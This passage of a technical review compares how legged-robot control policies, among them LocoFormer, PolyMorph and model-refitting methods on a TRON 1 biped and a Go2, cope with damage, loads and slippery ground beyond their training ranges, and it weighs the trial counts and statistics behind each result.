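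If doubling a range extends it equally on both sides and the simulator draws values uniformly, half of the draws for each parameter still fall inside the original range. With ten independent parameters, about one robot in 1,000 would fall inside the original ranges for all of them. Almost every run would be outside the training range on at least one parameter, though often only slightly.

This is good evidence that the memory remains useful beyond the training ranges, because the same policy improves as it collects more data in the new conditions. In most of the earlier cases, the researchers compared different policies. The test covers only the doubled ranges, so it does not show whether adaptation time helps more or less there than inside the training ranges. The body shapes also came from the same generator used in training.

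### Damaged and altered robots

The hardware demonstrations all ran the same policy on Unitree robots without retraining. According to Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), the company excluded these robots from the training set.

| Change | What happened | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Go2's knee locked while walking | Tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs | 2 to 3 seconds |
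| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then walked with large swings of the thighs | 7 to 8 seconds |
| Stilts fitted to the legs | A few unsteady steps, then a stable walk | Not given |
| Wheels disabled while rolling | Switched to walking, and back to rolling when the wheels worked again | Not given |
| Standing on two legs with no ankle motors | Fell at first, then walked and withstood pushes | Third attempt |

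The robot also adjusted its gait to an added weight, and a wheeled quadruped kept its balance with one or two legs locked. Liu and colleagues report that recovery with cut legs took 7 to 8 seconds in their main text, but "tens of seconds" in a caption. The shorter time fits within the policy's memory, but the longer one may not. If it doesn't, the policy would have lost its earliest observations by the time the robot recovered.

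The two-legged robot stood on a single point of contact per leg, which left the policy almost no time to identify the body before falling. Skild AI reports that the policy at first controlled it like a small humanoid with ankle motors, which the robot did not have. An adaptation module that resets after each fall would have the same short time to identify the body on every attempt. LocoFormer used its memory of the failed attempts in the next one.

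However, Liu and colleagues give no trial counts for any of these demonstrations. A robot that recovers only one time in five has an 89% chance of recovering at least once in ten attempts. The recovery times may describe a typical run or the best one. By contrast, Queeney and colleagues systematically scored performance with frozen joints, and Li and colleagues reported ten trials per condition when they restricted a Go2's leg.

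The hardware comparison with other controllers is also limited. Skild AI reports that a specialist controller flipped the robot over when its legs had been cut. The specialist lacked LocoFormer's varied training, so its failure does not show whether LocoFormer did better because of its memory or because of that training.

Skild AI says on the *LocoFormer* (2025) project page that the policy may adapt too slowly to sudden disturbances in some difficult bodies. It attributes this partly to training, in which each robot's shape and centre of mass stayed fixed for the whole episode. A knee that locks during a walk is therefore new to the policy both in its effect and because it happens partway through an episode. Bohlinger and Peters gave their simulated robots a new body about every ten seconds during training, but their policy received a description of each new body, so it did not have to detect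 the change.

### Outside the design space, or close to it

Liu and colleagues have some reason to call the results extrapolation. They state that three-legged robots lie outside the generator's design space, and that the stilts made the legs far longer relative to the body than in any training robot. The slow recovery with cut legs also suggests that the policy did not simply recognize a familiar body. In simulation, the network's internal representations of four humanoids separated into distinct clusters within five seconds, although it was given no description of the robots, but the cut-leg robot needed longer than that to find a working gait.

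But the generator may have produced bodies close to most of the altered ones. It varies joint limits, and a knee with very little range is close to a locked one. Whether it produced such knees depends on details that Liu and colleagues don't publish. They state only that they randomized the standard parameters over a much wider range than usual. Suppose the generator drew each knee's range separately and uniformly from 10% to 100% of normal. About one quadruped in five would then have at least one knee with less than 15% of its normal movement. If the lower limit were 50%, or if all four legs shared one draw, no robot would have just one nearly locked knee.

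The same question applies to the cut legs. Cutting removed the knee joints and shortened all four legs alike, leaving a symmetrical quadruped. The generator behind *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* deliberately produces such bodies by leaving out the lower leg and attaching the foot to the thigh, so cut legs would be nearly ordinary for a policy trained on those robots. LocoFormer's generator did not include this exact configuration, but short legs with stiff knees might produce similar movement.

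Disabling the wheels may have been the mildest change. Liu and colleagues describe the wheels as locked, but they set the control gains to zero. A motor with zero gains produces no torque, so the wheels may have been free to turn. Training varied the gains and included both rolling and walking robots, so the new element may have been the switch from rolling to walking during a run.

The stilts are the clearest case of a parameter outside its training range, since leg proportions probably varied in training and the new ratio was well above the maximum. Without the ratio or the maximum, it is impossible to say how far above. Ordinary feedback also helped the policy, which receives the joint angles at every step and can correct a stumble without identifying its cause.

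### Whether more bodies extend the range

Training on more bodies can fill a range more densely or widen it, and only widening it helps with bodies outside the original range. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* trained policies on different numbers of bodies from a set of 1,012 and tested them on a randomly held-out fifth of the set. Going from 5% of the training bodies to all of them could double the reward. The gain levelled off at around 100 bodies for quadrupeds, while humanoids kept improving. Collecting more data from only a few bodies soon stopped helping. The same generator produced the training and test bodies, so the study tested interpolation. Its results suggest that the range LocoFormer's 100,000 robots cover matters more than their number.

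Widening the training range has not always been enough. Bohlinger and Peters trained on 49 robots with up to 10 million variations and tested the policy on a fiftieth. It controlled two unfamiliar real quadrupeds well, one of which had a spine joint found in no training robot. An unfamiliar humanoid, the Booster T1, walked forwards and sideways but often fell when turning or walking backwards. The policy was too unstable to run on a real H1 until the researchers added the H1 to the training set. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) later reported better results, with a 100% survival rate on every unfamiliar humanoid tested. These robots were intact, so the results don't show what happens after damage.

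Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *PolyMorph*, provide the trial counts that LocoFormer lacks, although for a different kind of policy. Theirs receives a description of the robot's structure and trained on robots with two, three and four legs. On a 50 m outdoor route with slopes and steps, they ran two versions of the quadruped RaiBo in several configurations:

| Configuration | In training | Successful trials |
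|---|---|---|
| Four legs | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| Two legs | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, new arrangement | No | 7 of 10 |

If the two three-legged configurations were equally reliable, all three failures would occur in the new configuration only about 3% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because only one of the two robots ran the new configuration. In the failed trials, the robot lifted its swinging foot too little and caught it on branches or raised edges, but it generally recovered from slips.

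Even the three-legged robots, a shape included in training, differed from their simulated versions. The simulated robots had no fourth leg, but the researchers left it on the real robot with its joints locked, which added weight. The policy still worked in all 20 trials, which gives some support to LocoFormer's locked-knee result. An unmodelled change in weight seems to matter less than a new arrangement of legs.

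In simulation, a RaiBo missing one hind leg, as in training, followed its commanded speed with an average error of 0.19 m/s. With the opposite hind leg missing, the error was 0.48 m/s, although the second robot was essentially a mirror image of the first. The network has separate weights for each position in the body, which may explain why practice with one missing leg transferred poorly. However, a RaiBo with an unfamiliar fixed leg had an error of only 0.15 m/s.

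Extrapolation in mass was easier. Training covered quadrupeds from 11 to 52 kg, and the policy controlled a simulated 70 kg robot about as accurately as familiar ones. It was less precise on a 2.5 kg robot. Oh and colleagues conclude that generalization is "reliable only within the morphology range covered by training". *OmniAct* (2026), which studies unfamiliar robots outside locomotion, is consistent with this. Training on more bodies helped with similar robots, while a description of the robot's structure seemed to contribute much more at the edge of the training distribution.

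LocoFormer receives no such description, so it has to infer that information from its memory. The long history might let it succeed where PolyMorph struggles, but nobody has run the two policies on the same altered robot. The nearest comparison is a simulation in *Online Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, where a controller that estimates the body explicitly beat a baseline modelled on LocoFormer.

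Nobody appears to have independently repeated the hardware demonstrations. An outside reimplementation of *LocoFormer* is listed on PyPI, the public index of Python software, but it is labeled a work in progress. Skild AI has since turned to wider tasks. According to The Robot Report, its later model S1 learns a new task from a video of a person performing it, which does not test adaptation to a damaged body.

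### Measurements that would settle it

Liu and colleagues would resolve part of the dispute by publishing the longest leg relative to the body and the smallest range of knee motion used in training, and by stating whether the legs of one robot could differ. Readers could then tell whether each demonstration fell inside or outside the training ranges.

As a stricter test, researchers could retrain the policy without short legs, restricted knees or weak gains, then repeat the demonstrations in simulation over hundreds of runs. If the robot still recovered from cut legs, the policy would have learned to find new gaits for bodies unlike those it trained on, but if it no longer recovered, the original result depended on training with similar bodies. Gradually lengthening the stilts would test the same thing for leg length, and the result would be clearest if success dropped sharply just past the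 training maximum.

A separate experiment is needed to test the role of memory. After a robot with cut legs had found a working gait, the researchers could erase the policy's memory while the robot kept moving. If it went back to stepping in place for several seconds, the gait would depend on what was in the memory. If it kept walking, recent movement would be enough to sustain the gait, and the long history would matter only for finding it.

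## A biped carrying 80% of its own weight: retraining on data from the new conditions

LocoFormer found new gaits using only its memory, with its weights fixed. Test-time updates instead change a model, a policy or the choice of gait. RINA makes a small update of this kind by refitting a few coefficients within milliseconds, while larger updates can need half an hour of data or more. These larger updates can work far outside the original training range because the data come from the new conditions, but the robot has to collect the data before it can walk well.

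### Damaged legs and a library of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), a damaged six-legged robot searched a library of gaits prepared in advance. An algorithm built the library by testing 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot, which took about two weeks on one computer. It sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each leg spent on the ground, in steps of a quarter, which gives 5⁶ or 15,625 possible types. It kept the fastest gait of each type it found, about 13,000 in all.

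After damage, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures how fast it actually walks, and corrects the predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after one trial is:

new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed)

Suppose the simulator predicted 0.30 m/s for a gait and the damaged robot reached only 0.05 m/s. The predicted speed of a gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the tested one then drops from 0.28 m/s to 0.08 m/s, while the prediction for a very different gait stays the same. One bad trial can therefore rule out many similar gaits. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

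Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the search for each condition and compared the result with a standard hand-designed gait. These are median speeds:

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

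When the robot was damaged, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The simulator contained only the intact robot, so every kind of damage was an unmodelled change. But the robot reused gaits from the library, which already held some that barely used a given leg. Many of the gaits that still worked with a leg missing were of this kind. When the researchers searched directly over the 36 numbers that define a gait, without the library, they found no working gait.

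In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) removed the need for a person to reset the robot between trials. Their robots recovered most of their walking ability while carrying out a task among obstacles.

### A model that updates at every step

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, updated a model of the robot's movement instead of choosing among gaits. The model predicts the result of an action, and a planner uses it to pick actions that keep the robot on a set path. At every step, the controller adjusts the model's weights θ using the last M steps:

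θ′ = θ + ψ × gradient of the model's accuracy on the last M steps

Here ψ sets the size of the adjustment. Training chooses θ so that the adjusted weights θ′ predict the next few steps well. This is called meta-learning because the model learns to be easy to update. The controller plans with θ′, then discards it and starts again from θ at the next step, so bad updates cannot accumulate or erase what the model already learned.

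The robot was small, with six legs and two motors, one for each side. Nagabandi and colleagues trained the model on about 30 minutes of real movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. They then removed a leg, tilted the ground, gave the robot a load to pull and added errors to its position readings, none of which had occurred in training. In all four tests the robot followed its path better than it did with a fixed model. It also did better than with an ordinary model that received similar updates but had not been trained for them, so the benefit came from that training as well as the new data.

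On the three training surfaces, the updated and fixed models did about equally well. In a test with a simulated arm, five models were each trained with a different range of disturbing forces. The model trained without disturbing forces did worst and the one trained on the widest range did best, so the training range still mattered even though the weights could change.

### Fifty short walks

Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, updated the policy itself on the Minitaur, a quadruped with eight motors. The robot tries ten random variations of the policy's weights for three seconds each and keeps the best. It does this five times, for a total of 50 walks, or 150 seconds of data. Training in simulation finds starting weights that this search can improve quickly.

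In the first test on the real robot, Song and colleagues cut the battery voltage to 10 V and hung 500 g, about 8% of the robot's mass, on its right side. The robot veered to the right until the update straightened its path and doubled its reward. The voltage in training never fell below 14.8 V, but training also varied motor strength down to 70%. If a motor's output scales with both, the weakest simulated robot had about 62% of full output and the real robot about 60%, so the low battery weakened the motors only slightly more than training had. The off-centre load was not modelled in training.

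In the second test, tennis balls replaced the rubber feet to make the robot slip, and the update again let it walk farther. In both tests, a policy trained with plain domain randomization did about as well as the new policy before its update, but worse than the new policy after it. Updating the policy by estimating gradients instead did not help in the first test and made the policy worse on the slippery feet, probably because the measured rewards were too noisy. Measuring the reward required a motion-capture system, which limits the method to a laboratory.

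### Retraining a biped inside a learned model

Most of the robots above had at least four legs and could survive a poor gait. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to a harder case, the TRON 1, a robot of about 19 kg whose two legs end in points, so it has to keep stepping to stay upright. They tested it with 15 kg on its torso, about 80% of its weight, and separately on an oiled surface. The method has four phases.

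In the first phase, a teacher-student policy and a dynamics model train together in simulation, with payloads between −1 and 3 kg and friction between 0.4 and 1.2. The dynamics model uses the last 16 steps of measurements and actions to predict the next measurements, which cover the body's rotation and tilt and the position and speed of each joint. A second branch predicts quantities that the real robot cannot measure, such as forward speed, foot forces and whether the robot is about to fall. The reward depends on these quantities, so the model needs them to replace the simulator. The model also has its own adaptation module, which infers an encoding of the current physics from recent movement.

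The second phase collects about 30 minutes of data under the new condition, using 20 policies saved at different points in training, because data from one policy would cover too few situations. In simulation, a model trained on data from a single policy predicted steady walking for another policy that fell immediately. With the data held constant at 40,000 steps, policies improved inside the model scored 0.15 when the data came from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. The robot's 20 policies are few by comparison, although they provide more data, about 90,000 steps over 30 minutes at 50 steps a second.

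The third phase retrains the model on the new data. It updates only the branch that predicts measurable quantities, because the real robot provides no correct values for training the other branch. In tests under the heavy load, retraining cut the error in predicted forward speed from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s.

In the fourth phase, the policy practises inside the refitted model for two seconds at a time, and the robot is not needed. A policy can learn to exploit a model's mistakes, so the reward includes a penalty:

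reward = task reward − σ

The model makes several predictions at each step, and σ measures how much they disagree. Suppose one action earns a task reward of 2.2 with σ = 0.9, and another earns 2.0 with σ = 0.3. The policy prefers the second, at 1.7 against 1.3, because the model is more certain of the result. Dai and colleagues tested these choices in 500 simulated runs for each version:

| Version of the method | Success, heavy load | Success, low friction |
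|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No penalty for uncertainty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Penalty ten times as strong | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| Practice in 0.2-second stretches | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| Practice in 20-second stretches | 71.4% | 12.6% |
| Model without the code for the physics | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Long practice runs in the model worked poorly because the model's errors add up from step to step. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance because it kept the policy close to its existing behavior.

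### Five policies in simulation

Dai and colleagues compared their method with four others in a simulator not used for training. The robot received a new speed command every ten seconds. The score was the share of 100 commands it completed without failing, averaged over three training runs. The wide training range covered payloads from −1 to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5.

| Policy | Test conditions relative to training | Success, 15 kg | Success, friction 0.25 |
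|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | Past a bound | 3% | 54% |
| Wide range | Inside the range | 0% | 0% |
| RMA, wide range | Inside the range | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | Trained for the estimated values | 96% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues | Updated with data from the new condition | 97% | 99% |

The narrow-range policy fell backwards soon after starting with the load. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of torque, but their own policy carried the same load with less torque on average (28 N m compared with 31 N m), so the narrow-range policy lacked a suitable gait rather than torque.

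A very broad training range can lead a policy to adopt an unwanted gait. The wide-range policy learned to walk on its knees, which lowered its centre of mass and kept it stable across the whole range. Dai and colleagues counted this as a failure because they wanted upright walking, so the 0% does not mean that the robot fell. The reward penalized a low body and contact by parts other than the feet, but apparently not enough to outweigh the benefit of staying up. Stronger penalties might have prevented the kneeling, so the result reflects the reward as well as the range. Widening the mass range had worked better on the Go2, but a quadruped has a much larger base of support, and the Go2's range was much narrower.

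The RMA policy, trained on the same wide range, did not kneel. Estimating the context therefore helped a lot here, unlike in GRAM's simulations, where the adaptive and plain policies scored almost the same. This is probably because a single gait could not suit both an unloaded biped and one carrying 20 kg.

RMA was interpolating in these tests, since the 15 kg load and the friction of 0.25 both lie well inside its training range. It still failed three commands in ten with the load, and the Go2 with restricted joints had also failed with payloads inside its range. Dai and colleagues did not train RMA on the narrow range, which would have let them test it outside its training range.

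RMA's result with the load is also uncertain, because its success rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across training runs. If RMA and the new method were equally good on average, a gap of at least 27 points between two sets of three runs would occur about one time in five. The new method's more consistent advantage was in how well the robot walked. Under the load, the new method's error in following commanded speed was 0.24 m/s against RMA's 0.44, and it used 34% less power. On the slippery floor the speed errors were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.28 m/s.

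RMA also needed no data from the new conditions. The new method and system identification each used about 30 minutes of it.

### When system identification picks the wrong floor

System identification here means fitting two numbers, the added mass and the friction coefficient, so that the simulator reproduces the recorded movement. A new policy then trains in the simulator with those values. For the 15 kg load, this worked almost as well as the new method, at 96%. This is unsurprising because the simulator can represent a load fixed to the torso exactly.

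For the slippery floor, the fit returned a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of the true 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every command. A policy trained for 0.89 will push sideways up to three and a half times as hard as the floor allows. The error may be because friction affects movement only when a foot slips. While the feet hold, a simulator produces the same motion with a coefficient of 0.5 or 0.9, so much of the recorded data is of little use for estimating it.

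The policy with the wrong estimate did worse than the narrow-range policy, which completed 54% of commands without any new data. A policy trained for one condition lacks the tolerance gained by training on a range of conditions, so using a precise but wrong estimate can be worse than having no estimate. The learned model avoids this failure because it isn't limited to a single coefficient for modeling the slipping.

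### On the real robot

Dai and colleagues repeated the process on the physical robot, with about 30 minutes of data for each condition. They then ran five trials per condition:

| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 15 kg on the torso | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Plastic sheet coated with oil | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Before retraining, the loaded robot sagged and stepped irregularly. Afterwards it stayed upright with a regular gait, and it also walked outdoors with a payload. All four successes under the load came from the retrained policy. Five trials per policy is a small sample, but if retraining made no difference, all four would come from the retrained policy only about 2% of the time.

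The hardware trials did not include RMA, the wide-range policy, or system identification. They show that retraining was much better than leaving the policy unchanged, but not that it was better than an adaptation module trained on heavy loads. The missing comparison matters most for the slippery floor, where RMA nearly matched the new method in simulation.

The policy that failed all ten trials may itself have been adaptive, because the retraining starts from the student, which has an adaptation module much like RMA's. If the "before" policy is the same student, a learned adaptation module failed on hardware with five times its maximum training load. RMA's A1 walked with twice its maximum training load, but it had four legs and carried no more than its own weight.

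### The same approach on a quadruped

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports more hardware trials of a similar method on a Unitree Go2. Its controller also learns a dynamics model in simulation and refits it to real data, but it plans with that model instead of retraining a policy. It samples hundreds of possible action sequences 50 times a second, predicts the outcome of each and acts on the best ones. The networks that score the outcomes are not updated after simulation.

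One test was a slope covered in Teflon, with plastic wrapped around the robot's feet. The other was a 5 cm layer of memory foam, an unmodelled change because the simulator had only rigid ground. The robot collected 36 minutes of data on the slope and 32 on the foam. For comparison, Levy and colleagues also updated a policy directly with two standard reinforcement learning methods, IQL and RLPD, on the same amount of data:

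| Controller | Slippery slope | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, before refitting | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Learned model, after refitting | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Policy, before updating | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Policy, updated with IQL | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Policy, updated with RLPD | 0 of 15 | Stopped, robot unstable |

Refitting the model worked far better than updating the policy directly. Levy and colleagues explain that direct updates change everything the policy has learned at once, so the robot can lose the ability to walk before it adapts to the new surface. A model only has to learn to predict what happens next, and every recorded step includes that outcome. Performance collapsed when refitting also changed the network that encodes the robot's state.

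The rows before the update also bear on learned adaptation, because they show that access to recent movement was not enough to cope with these surfaces. Both the model and the policy received half a second of movement history, so in principle they could have inferred that the floor was slippery. Yet the model predicted that a front foot would hold on the Teflon just before the foot slipped. This is only indirect evidence about RMA, because neither controller trained with its teacher and student scheme.

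### Time, falls and a policy for one condition

RMA's module responds to a new load in about half a second, while Dai and colleagues' method needs half an hour of walking plus an unreported amount of time to refit the model and retrain the policy. That delay is acceptable for a robot that will carry the same equipment every day, but too long for one that steps onto an oily patch.

The robot must also collect the data with policies that cannot yet handle the new conditions. Dai and colleagues describe their 20 policies as controllable enough to keep collection safe, but the policy they started from failed all ten of its hardware trials, and they do not report how many times the robot fell. Their simulated results allow a rough estimate. The narrow-range policy failed 97% of ten-second commands under the load, and half an hour contains 180 such commands, so the robot would fail about 174 times.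 The same calculation gives about 83 failures on the slippery floor. The true number could be far lower, because a person or a frame may have held the robot up and some of the 20 policies may have done better. The researchers name safer data collection as their next step.

Updating a policy directly on a robot can be riskier still, because the robot has to try each new version. Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations while a Go2 policy learned under changed physics, apparently in a second simulator that stood in for the real robot. They deliberately started from a fragile policy. Ordinary updates caused an average of 14 failures for a trot and 69 for a jump, while their method caused none for the trot and two for the jump.

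The method reduced failures in two ways. A separate recovery policy takes over when the robot is about to fall, and the update can change each layer's weights only by a rank-one matrix. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs then has 1,024 numbers to learn instead of 262,144. On a real Go2, an hour of training with this method raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while ordinary updates with the same recovery policy levelled off near −15.

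Special equipment can also limit the damage from falls. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm supports a humanoid while it learns to walk on a treadmill. The arm uses a force sensor to detect failures, lifts the humanoid so it can start again, and gradually reduces its support. This works in a laboratory but not in the field, where a robot might meet an unexpected floor.

The last drawback is that the new policy suits one condition, though that is partly the purpose of retraining. *LoopSR* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that training for many environments can reduce performance in any particular one, and proposes that robots keep refining their policies after deployment. The biped's lower power use under its load fits that argument. But Dai and colleagues did not test the retrained policy without the 15 kg load, so it is unknown whether the robot can still walk normally without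 it. The failure of the policy trained for a friction of 0.89 shows how badly a specialized policy can do under the wrong conditions.

Keeping the original policy alongside the retrained one would solve part of the problem, but the robot would need to estimate its context to recognize when to switch. Nagabandi and colleagues' controller avoids this by returning to its original weights at every step. Dai and colleagues retrained separately for the load and for the oil and did not test the two together, so a loaded biped on an oily floor might need another half hour of data, collected in the condition where it is most likely to fall.
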